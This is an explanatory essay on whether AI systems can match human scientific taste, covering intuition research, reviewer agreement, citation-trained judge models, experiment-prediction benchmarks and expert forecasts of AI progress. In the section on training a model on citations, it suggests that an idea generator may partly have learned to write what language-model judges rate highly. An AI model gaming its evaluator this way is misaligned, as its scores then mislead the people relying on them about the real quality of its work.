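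To their surprise, the two mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse who has seen many sick babies recognizes that a new one resembles earlier cases, even if she can't say how. For this to work, the signs she notices must predict what happens next, and she must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

Chess meets both conditions, and masters learn to recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet the first. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of experienced political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because history is too complicated for anyone to predict that far ahead.

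Science is harder to classify. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among physicists, mathematicians and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. But they think most experts are good at some parts of their job and bad at others. A physicist who can see at a glance that a calculation is wrong may have no idea which theory will matter in thirty years.

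The difference probably depends on feedback. A biologist who thinks a culture looks unhealthy finds out within days whether she was right, and she may make thousands of these judgements. But if she starts a major project every five years, she will see about eight results in a 40-year career. She also sees results only from the projects she chose. Funders have the same problem, since they rarely find out what would have come of the proposals they rejected.

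Intuition can fail scientists even when they know the relevant rules. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments needed. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly. The AI agents that gave up on ideas after tiny tests made the same kind of mistake.

### How often do reviewers agree?

If experts could reliably recognize good research, they should usually agree about it. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite an analysis of 48 studies of peer review, in which reviewers' agreement came to only 0.17 on a scale called kappa:

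κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. Two reviewers who each accept half of all papers would agree 50% of the time if they chose at random, and 58.5% of the time if their kappa were 0.17.

This also limits how accurate they can be. Suppose each paper is either good or bad, and two reviewers make independent mistakes. If each is right 71% of the time, they will agree about 59% of the time, because 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59. If they share some prejudices, they must be right even less often to agree that rarely. (Some disagreement is harmless, as when one reviewer checks the statistics and another the theory.)

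Disagreement among reviewers can hurt unusual ideas even if none of them dislikes novelty. Suppose three reviewers judge proposals independently, and a funder supports only those that all three approve. A safe proposal that each reviewer has an 80% chance of approving will be funded 51% of the time, while an unusual one that each has a 50% chance of approving will be funded only 12.5% of the time.

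Gong and colleagues also tested whether experts could recognize ideas that had done well. They took 120 recent papers on management, kept only the research question and the theory behind it, and asked people and AI models which of four tiers of journal had published each one:

| Who judged | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 48 journal editors and board members | 36.2% | 41.6% |
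| 174 junior researchers | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 11 leading AI models from early 2026 | 31.1% | not given |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The editors did only slightly better than the junior researchers. Seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who would be accurate. The AI models did worse than both groups, and six of them never put any idea in the bottom tier. However, the journal that published a paper is only a rough guide to its quality. Reviewers were so inconsistent that luck must have decided some of the tiers, which means nobody could have scored 100%.

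### Rewards that arrive decades late

People learn from feedback and AI systems learn by reinforcement, so both need to find out whether they were right. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Michael Nielsen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how anyone recognizes scientific progress. The question matters for AI because developers want to train models on scientific discovery, but it may take longer than any training run or career to find out whether a theory is right.

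Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. His model was no more accurate than Ptolemy's ancient one, which astronomers had been adjusting for centuries, and it wasn't clearly simpler. If the Earth moved, the nearest stars should also have shifted slightly over the year, but nobody measured this shift until Friedrich Bessel in 1838. An AI system rewarded for accurate predictions in 1543 would have stayed with Ptolemy's model. The Sun-centred model became much more accurate only after Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses.

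The same decision can also succeed in one case and fail in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier concluded that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein finally explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity. A model rewarded for predicting Neptune would have learned to predict the nonexistent planet too.

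This is a good reason to think it will be hard to train AI to judge grand theories, but it doesn't show that people judge them well. Copernicus died in 1543 and never got the feedback either. Later scientists can study what happened to his theory, but a language model can read the same history.

### Training a model on citations

Developers who can't wait to see which ideas succeed have looked for a substitute reward that already exists in large quantities. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one had far more citations than the other.

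They first trained a model called Scientific Judge to read the titles and abstracts of a pair of papers, reason in writing and predict which had more citations. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Scientific Thinker read a highly cited paper and wrote a group of G possible follow-up projects. Scientific Judge compared each project with every other one in the group, which gave each a reward:

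reward = comparisons won / (G − 1)

For example, if one of five projects beats three of the others, its reward is 3/4. This only requires choosing the better of two ideas at a time, which is much easier than deciding how good one idea is in absolute terms.

On 1,000 new pairs, the best version of Scientific Judge chose correctly 82.7% of the time. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended, and it could also predict which of two conference papers had received better reviews. So the model had learned a pattern that extends beyond the papers it trained on. But GPT-5.4, which had no special training in judging papers, scored 81.6%, and the difference could be due to chance.

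The evidence about ideas is weaker. Three other language models rated Scientific Thinker's ideas above those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the team replaced Scientific Judge with a judge that had never been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. So most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations, and some of it may have come from learning to write what language models rate highly. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which is a serious gap because the AI ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues lost their advantage when people carried them out.

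### Is approval the same as good judgement?

Citations measure attention, which depends partly on how many people work on a topic and how well known the authors are. Tong and colleagues checked for the effect of fame by comparing papers linked to the same professor, and training still improved the model's choices. But attention is a poor guide to the value of neglected ideas. In one of their examples, Scientific Judge ranked a paper higher partly because its topic seemed likely to stay relevant for longer. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it would not help a scientist find an important topic that everyone else is ignoring.

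Gong and colleagues trained models on journals' decisions instead, because citations accumulate only after publication and depend on where a paper appeared. They gave small models a few thousand research ideas, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published it. The best model assigned 59.2% of the management ideas to the correct tier, compared with 41.6% for the editors. Across eight social sciences, the models were about 95% accurate on the tenth of cases where their confidence was highest.

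A model that had to reason in writing before answering learned less from the same records, reaching only 40.3%. This fits Simon's idea that taste is a kind of recognition. But the models learned to recognize what journals accept, and absorbed any biases in those decisions. Standards also change, and a model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 put about 50% too many recent ideas in the top tier.

The model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings has a similar limitation, since those scientists tended to prefer hypotheses like their own.

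Using such a model to make decisions could also make it look better than it is. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he was often right because he didn't wash his hands and was spreading the disease. If funders relied on a model that predicts citations, the topics it scored highly would attract more money and researchers, and so more citations, even if other topics were better.

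A safer approach is to train models on which ideas worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of pairs of ideas for reaching the same goal, each labeled with the idea that scored higher on a public test. The labels don't depend on anyone's approval, but the method works only where such a test exists.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

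Experiments allow a fairer comparison between people and AI because the result doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the idea. For each question in *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) described an artificial dataset and three ways of training a small neural network on it, then asked which would work best. They had run all three many times and kept only questions with a consistent winner. Leading models answered about 76% of 500 questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Ten machine learning researchers, who each answered 50 of the questions, averaged 51%, and the best of them got 66%.

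People may have done better than the models on questions where the three options differed only in the design of the network. The best researcher scored 65% on these, most of the leading models scored around 60%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 38%. But probably only about 17 of each researcher's 50 questions were of this kind, so the best score may represent 11 correct answers. The models also gave too little weight to the data, and their accuracy fell to between 46% and 50% when a change in the data alone changed the winner.

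A simple statistical formula, fitted to other questions of the same type, scored 74.2%, nearly as good as the leading models. Psychologists have known about this kind of result since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple formulas. The formulas did better in almost all of them. One reason is that people may judge the same case differently on different days.

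Choosing the most likely winner is only part of good judgement, since a researcher also needs to know how likely it is to win. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Researchers average the scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better.

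*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether AI agents can predict which of their own experiments will succeed. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, they set a threshold for success and estimated the probability of passing it. They also ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they judged them to be. Other agents then tried to run them all. The models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments usually passed.

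The models had some foresight, but researching the topic added little. A fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the original paper and the plans. Their rankings of experiments were less impressive. The experiment an agent ranked highest was the one AI auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. No people made forecasts, so we can't tell from this study whether a human researcher would have chosen better.

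### Designing a series of experiments

Researchers usually make a series of predictions, running an experiment and learning from it before choosing the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight unpublished problems in AI research. The experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each participant, human or model, decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out, so programming skill made little difference. Each had 40 hours of computing time on a single processor.

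Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently each model used its time:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

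The human experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. The same weakness led other agents to build papers on very little evidence.

Every problem also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the problems without a score, so they might have struggled as well. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they classified, or in any of the human solutions.

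### Predicting scientific advances

Predicting what an entire field will achieve is harder. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 and asked six models whether each would happen, how and when. One question was whether researchers would find a way to strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening certain side effects.

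GPT-5.4 chose the correct method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. When predicting whether an advance would happen, all six models were right between about 45% and 53% of the time, less than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". GPT-5.4 also predicted that advances would arrive more than nine months later than they did, on average.

These results are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they look. GPT-5.4 was right only about half the time even on advances published early enough to be in its training data. Many of the false statements were slightly altered versions of real findings, so the test may have measured attention to detail as much as foresight. The test of dates is also slightly unfair because the collection leaves out everything that appeared after March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for a long wait would seem too pessimistic.

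The study's title is still justified, because a model can be good at explaining how something might work without being able to predict whether anyone will achieve it. But no human experts answered the questions, and Tetlock's findings are a good reason not to assume experts would have done well.

### Superforecasters against AI

Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, have competed with AI on questions about politics, economics and other current events. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, while GPT-4.5 had 0.101. This is roughly like giving a 72% chance, rather than a 68% chance, to whatever then happens. Models had already overtaken the typical member of the public.

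The superforecasters still led in early 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it raises fair objections to the test. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial markets, where having the data matters more than judgement. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one could eventually win by luck. Most of these objections would make an AI victory less convincing, so they give little reason to doubt the human lead.

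The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving people and AI the same questions before anyone knows the answers. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the four wins could have been chance. The professionals were still ahead of individual models in May 2026. In a larger contest that spring, a system using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered most of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

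Some developers have claimed that AI already matches superforecasters, usually after testing it on questions whose answers are already known. The answers can leak into such tests through the model's training data or through news articles that a search engine has misdated. In one such test, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, where lower is better. Leaked answers to just 3% of the questions could account for that difference.

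The live contests are more trustworthy, but they were held before the strongest current models came out. AI systems had been improving steadily, so the human lead may now be smaller or gone. Few of the questions were about science, so the results are better evidence that some people can forecast well than that scientists can pick the right project.

### Choosing what to work on

Two studies come closer to that choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to rate AI-written proposals for AI safety research. It then tested whether other researchers and AI models could tell which of two proposals the raters had preferred. The other researchers picked the preferred proposal 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

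This is a real human lead, but people had an advantage because the correct answer was whatever other people preferred. A model with better judgement than the researchers would have lost points for disagreeing with them. Baig and colleagues also kept only the 92 pairs on which the raters had clear and confident preferences. Researchers' first impressions agreed 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among those who felt sure after discussing the proposals with a colleague. They were agreeing with people from a different discussion, so persuasion by a partner doesn't explain the rise. Some had misread a proposal the first time.

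*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals in four research areas with the work that people in those areas went on to do. The models often found the right general direction but seldom the specific approach that researchers pursued. They reached only 18% of the human level at matching the researchers' ideas. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals as well presented but less likely to succeed than the human papers. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these weren't opportunities people had missed. However, the human ideas came from papers, so researchers had probably already dropped the ones that failed.

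People are better than AI at choosing between research proposals when judged by other researchers' standards. The best human judges were also better at forecasting world events, at least until the spring of 2026, and they seem better at telling a real effect from a lucky result. AI is better at predicting the results of small machine learning experiments and at choosing which experiment to run next when each can be scored quickly. With special training, it is also better than editors at guessing which journals will accept an idea.

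AI mostly leads where feedback is fast and plentiful, which is also where Kahneman and Klein would expect people to develop trustworthy intuitions. Slow feedback makes it hard to train AI, but equally hard for people to learn or for anyone to check who was right. Nobody has measured whether people or AI would choose better problems to spend the next ten years on. As a modest start, Kanke suggests giving researchers and AI agents the same budget to divide among their own ideas and seeing whose money produces more.

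## What have forecasters expected, and were they right?

Nobody knows how good AI will be at research in 2035, but forecasters can put odds and dates on particular achievements, and some of those dates have passed. Comparing those forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how much to trust forecasts about the decades ahead.

### Three hundred experts and a $1 million problem

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people every month and plans to continue for at least three years. The 339 experts are computer scientists who study AI, economists, people who work in the AI industry, and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute specifies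 in advance how it will decide each answer, and forecasters earn more if they are accurate.

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put it at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same odds. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

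Many of the experts who gave low odds doubted that AI was creative enough. They wrote that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that current models could not make. One specialist thought AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Others pointed out that people had solved just one of the seven problems in 25 years. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

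Forecasters who gave high odds stressed that mathematics is verifiable and that AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within 18 months. He was nearly right about the date, but the lab was OpenAI, which released a Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

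### Scoring the forecast

If OpenAI's proof counts, the event happened about a year after the panel made its forecasts. A 20% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, which is much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

But the answer to the panel's question is "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution with substantial help from AI. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will not consider a solution until at least two years after publication, so the 2026 proofs can't qualify by the end of 2027.

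Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel's report, had noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030, largely because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. A small prediction market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, was more optimistic still. In July 2025 it gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. The scores depend heavily on whether the 2026 proofs count:

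| Forecast | Probability | Score if the proofs count | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Prediction market, by 2029 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mayland's 2% will almost certainly be right under the rules, but it was based on a waiting period, not a judgement about AI. Some of the other forecasters probably lowered their odds for the same reason, so nobody can tell how much of the panel's caution about 2030 came from doubts about AI and how much from the rules.

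The official answer for 2030 is still open. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof*, OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, but the institute accepts no direct submissions and could consider the proof anyway. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers, but the prize rules also require publication in a qualifying outlet.

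Even a score of 0.64 doesn't show that the panel is bad at forecasting. If a panel correctly gives a 20% chance to each of five unrelated events, at least one of them will happen 67% of the time. A single result is more useful for comparing forecasters. If one forecaster gave an event a 60% chance and another gave it 20%, the event happening triples the odds in favour of the first. That is a reason to listen more to the first next time, but not to ignore the second.

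Judging forecasters' accuracy fairly requires many questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the pooled forecasts predicted, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus also expected a longer wait. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to settle a Millennium problem by itself and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed. The stricter wording also makes it debatable whether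 OpenAI's agents were working independently, since staff moved them between problems and passed on useful results.

### A share of the vote is not a probability

The institute corrected how it reported another of the panel's results. It had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI helps with tasks such as literature reviews, but people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. In the "moderate" scenario, automated laboratories with human assistants advance quickly, but their inventions are only incremental improvements. In the "rapid" scenario, AI does years of research in days, weeks or months, while people mostly set the broad direction.

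On average, the experts expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid". The institute first reported these figures as the chances of slow and rapid progress, but changed its wording after readers pointed out the mistake. Someone who is certain that a party will get 23% of the vote does not give it a 23% chance of winning. The correction doesn't affect the Millennium question, which asked for a probability directly.

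The choice of scenarios may also have made the answers look more optimistic than the experts were. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes the objection that even the "slow" scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030. A Morgan Stanley analyst with a record of optimism about robots did not expect a general-purpose household robot until around 2035. Anyone who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario describes had no option that matched their view.

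### Other forecasts, too low and too high

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted developments related to threats to humanity. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

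The forecasters did not generally underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Underestimating how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses on AI, so they should not be counted as separate failures. Over the full set of questions, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended current trends, much as Google Flu Trends did worse than a one-line rule.

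Surveys of AI researchers are harder to score because they mostly concern distant dates. In the 2023 survey from the best-known series, run by Katja Grace and colleagues, nearly 2,800 researchers collectively gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060. But respondents in 2023 who were asked when machines could fully take over every occupation collectively gave a date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

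Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the nearer-term predictions from the 2016 survey in this series and calculated a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than always saying 50%. Deciding which milestones AI had reached was partly subjective. Murphy and colleagues add that any payment to participants in Grace's surveys did not depend on their accuracy.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. These were some of their median forecasts:

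| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
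| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about how well AI would fix software and expected more public concern than there was, so their errors did not all go one way. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for when human-level machines will arrive.

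Experts on the LEAP panel have continued to underestimate test scores. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The five-year gap may overstate the experts' error, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and one reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three in total.

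In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Predictions for the decades ahead

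That spring survey also asked about artificial general intelligence. The panel's definition was a commercially available system that outperforms at least 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by the 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters expected it slightly sooner.

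The panel had also become more confident that AI would matter. Among experts who answered both surveys, 38% at first thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble that of electricity or the car. Nine months later, 53% thought so. All of these answers came before the most famous mathematical results of 2026.

Those results changed some people's minds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

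The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that AI improving itself would lead to systems better than any human expert before 2029. Epoch AI suggests that Erdil disagrees with people who have much earlier dates less about how fast test scores will rise than about how much high scores reveal about the ability to do real work. If that is still Erdil's reason, a run of brilliant proofs is weaker evidence for him than it is for Patel.

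Others think institutions will hold back AI's effects even if its abilities grow quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly those effects arrive. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. In the Forecasting Research Institute interview, he predicted that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert predicted 7.3%. He expected regulators and the need to expand city by city to slow the cars' rollout.

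The median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up 5% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. From 2011 to 2020, a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to approval. Drugs face this delay whether people or AI discover them, so even if AI becomes far better than people at finding drugs, patients may not notice for years.

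The human lead has also shrunk in forecasting itself. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI agents to be statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. AI agents also held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had doubted that language models could compete, partly because they didn't seem good at generating insights near the frontier of knowledge. He dropped that objection once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

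### Do mistakes about mathematics tell us about other research?

A forecasting question needs an answer that everyone can accept, so forecasters tend to ask about things that are easy to score. AI also tends to improve fastest at those things. The forecasting record may therefore make AI progress look faster than it would if open-ended research were as easy to score.

A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored her own predictions. In January 2026, she had given about a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI could write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. She had given the same odds that it could organise a typical wedding for 100 guests, including choosing the venue, dealing with caterers and planning the seating. By August, she thought AI had met the mathematics prediction in spirit, though it might not yet explain its results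 well enough to write the paper. She thought it was still far from being able to organise the wedding, because its reliability and judgement were poor on long, real-world projects.

Planning a wedding is like research in that it involves many decisions that no computer can check, and someone has to notice when the plan is going wrong. The comparison is imperfect, though, and two predictions are too few to establish a pattern.

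A simple calculation shows how much the Navier–Stokes proof should change expectations. Suppose that in 2025 someone thought three views equally likely: that AI lacks the creativity for original research, that it improves quickly only where a computer can check the answers, and that it improves quickly at all kinds of research. Suppose they also put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 2% on the first view and 20% on each of the others. Once AI solves one, the probability that it lacks creativity falls from 33% to about 5% by Bayes' rule. The other two views each rise to about 48%, because the proof doesn't favour either over the other.

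Some forecasters gave low odds because they thought AI lacked creativity. That argument failed, so they should trust it less when they predict other kinds of research. But those who gave high odds because proofs are verifiable can't use the same argument to predict success at open-ended research. Patel's extrapolation from mathematics to AI research is strongest for work that a computer can score, such as making a model train faster. It is weaker for choosing which questions to study, and weaker still for fields where an experiment takes years.

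Some of the panel expected this kind of split. One expert wrote that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming while reasoning about "the messy open world" still needed new breakthroughs. The LEAP panel also predicted which weaknesses its members would still consider serious at the end of 2030. The median expert expected 55% of them to name AI's limited ability to judge its own thinking and keep learning, 50% to name its limited ability to generalise beyond its training, and only 30% to name shallow reasoning. The institute plans to ask the panel in January 2031. A vote is less objective than a proof checker, but it can cover abilities that no benchmark measures well.

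These forecasts reveal little about what working scientists expect. The panel recruits people who study, build or make policy about AI, and did not set out to include biologists, chemists or physicists. Codreanu and colleagues did survey scientists, but about how AI was affecting their work, not whether it would match their creativity. The panel's spring 2026 survey came closer, as it included a question on whether AI would make people better or worse at thinking creatively over the next 20 years. But someone could expect AI to make people more creative and still overtake them.

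## What would people still decide if AI were better at research?

Even if AI becomes better than people at both having and judging ideas, people might still do some of the work. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still leaves him the typing, because doing it herself would take time away from her cases.

### When AI is better at everything

Imagine a laboratory with 10 hours of computing time a day and four scientists who can each spend five hours on ideas. In an hour, they can do this much:

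| | Ideas generated | Ideas judged |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 |
| One scientist | 1 | 10 |

The AI is 100 times as fast as a scientist at generating ideas and 10 times as fast at judging them, and its judgements are at least as good. An idea is no use until someone has judged it. Working alone, the AI would spend five hours generating ideas and five judging them, and finish 500 a day. If the scientists use their 20 hours to judge 200 ideas, the AI can generate 600 and judge the other 400, so the laboratory finishes 600. If the scientists generated ideas instead, it would finish only 510.

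Economists call this comparative advantage. The AI gives up generating one idea for each idea it judges, while a scientist gives up only a tenth of one, so it makes sense for the scientists to judge, even though they are worse at it. The example only works if computing time is limited. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) imagines AI that is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer, and points out that every request to a model would still use energy, hardware and time.

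However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a job. The scientists' 20 hours add 100 ideas, but so would two more hours of computing. If computing costs $50 an hour, those two hours cost $100, so an hour of a scientist's judgement is worth $5. If a bad choice would waste a $100,000 experiment, it may also be cheaper to wait for the AI, which has better judgement. And if the laboratory can test only 50 ideas a day, it gains little by finishing 600 instead of 500. It mainly needs to pick the right 50, which the AI would do better in this example.

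### Searching through combinations

Slow testing is also important in a model by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter that is also called *AI in Science*. They treat research as a search for useful combinations. Three existing ideas can form seven combinations, if each idea on its own counts as one, and 30 ideas can form more than a billion. A team can examine only a tiny fraction of these, so it needs judgement to decide where to look. They define a team's productivity as

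productivity = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is how often the team finds a good question, and β is how readily it finds an idea that might answer that question. The chance that a test succeeds is γ, and the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time is δ.

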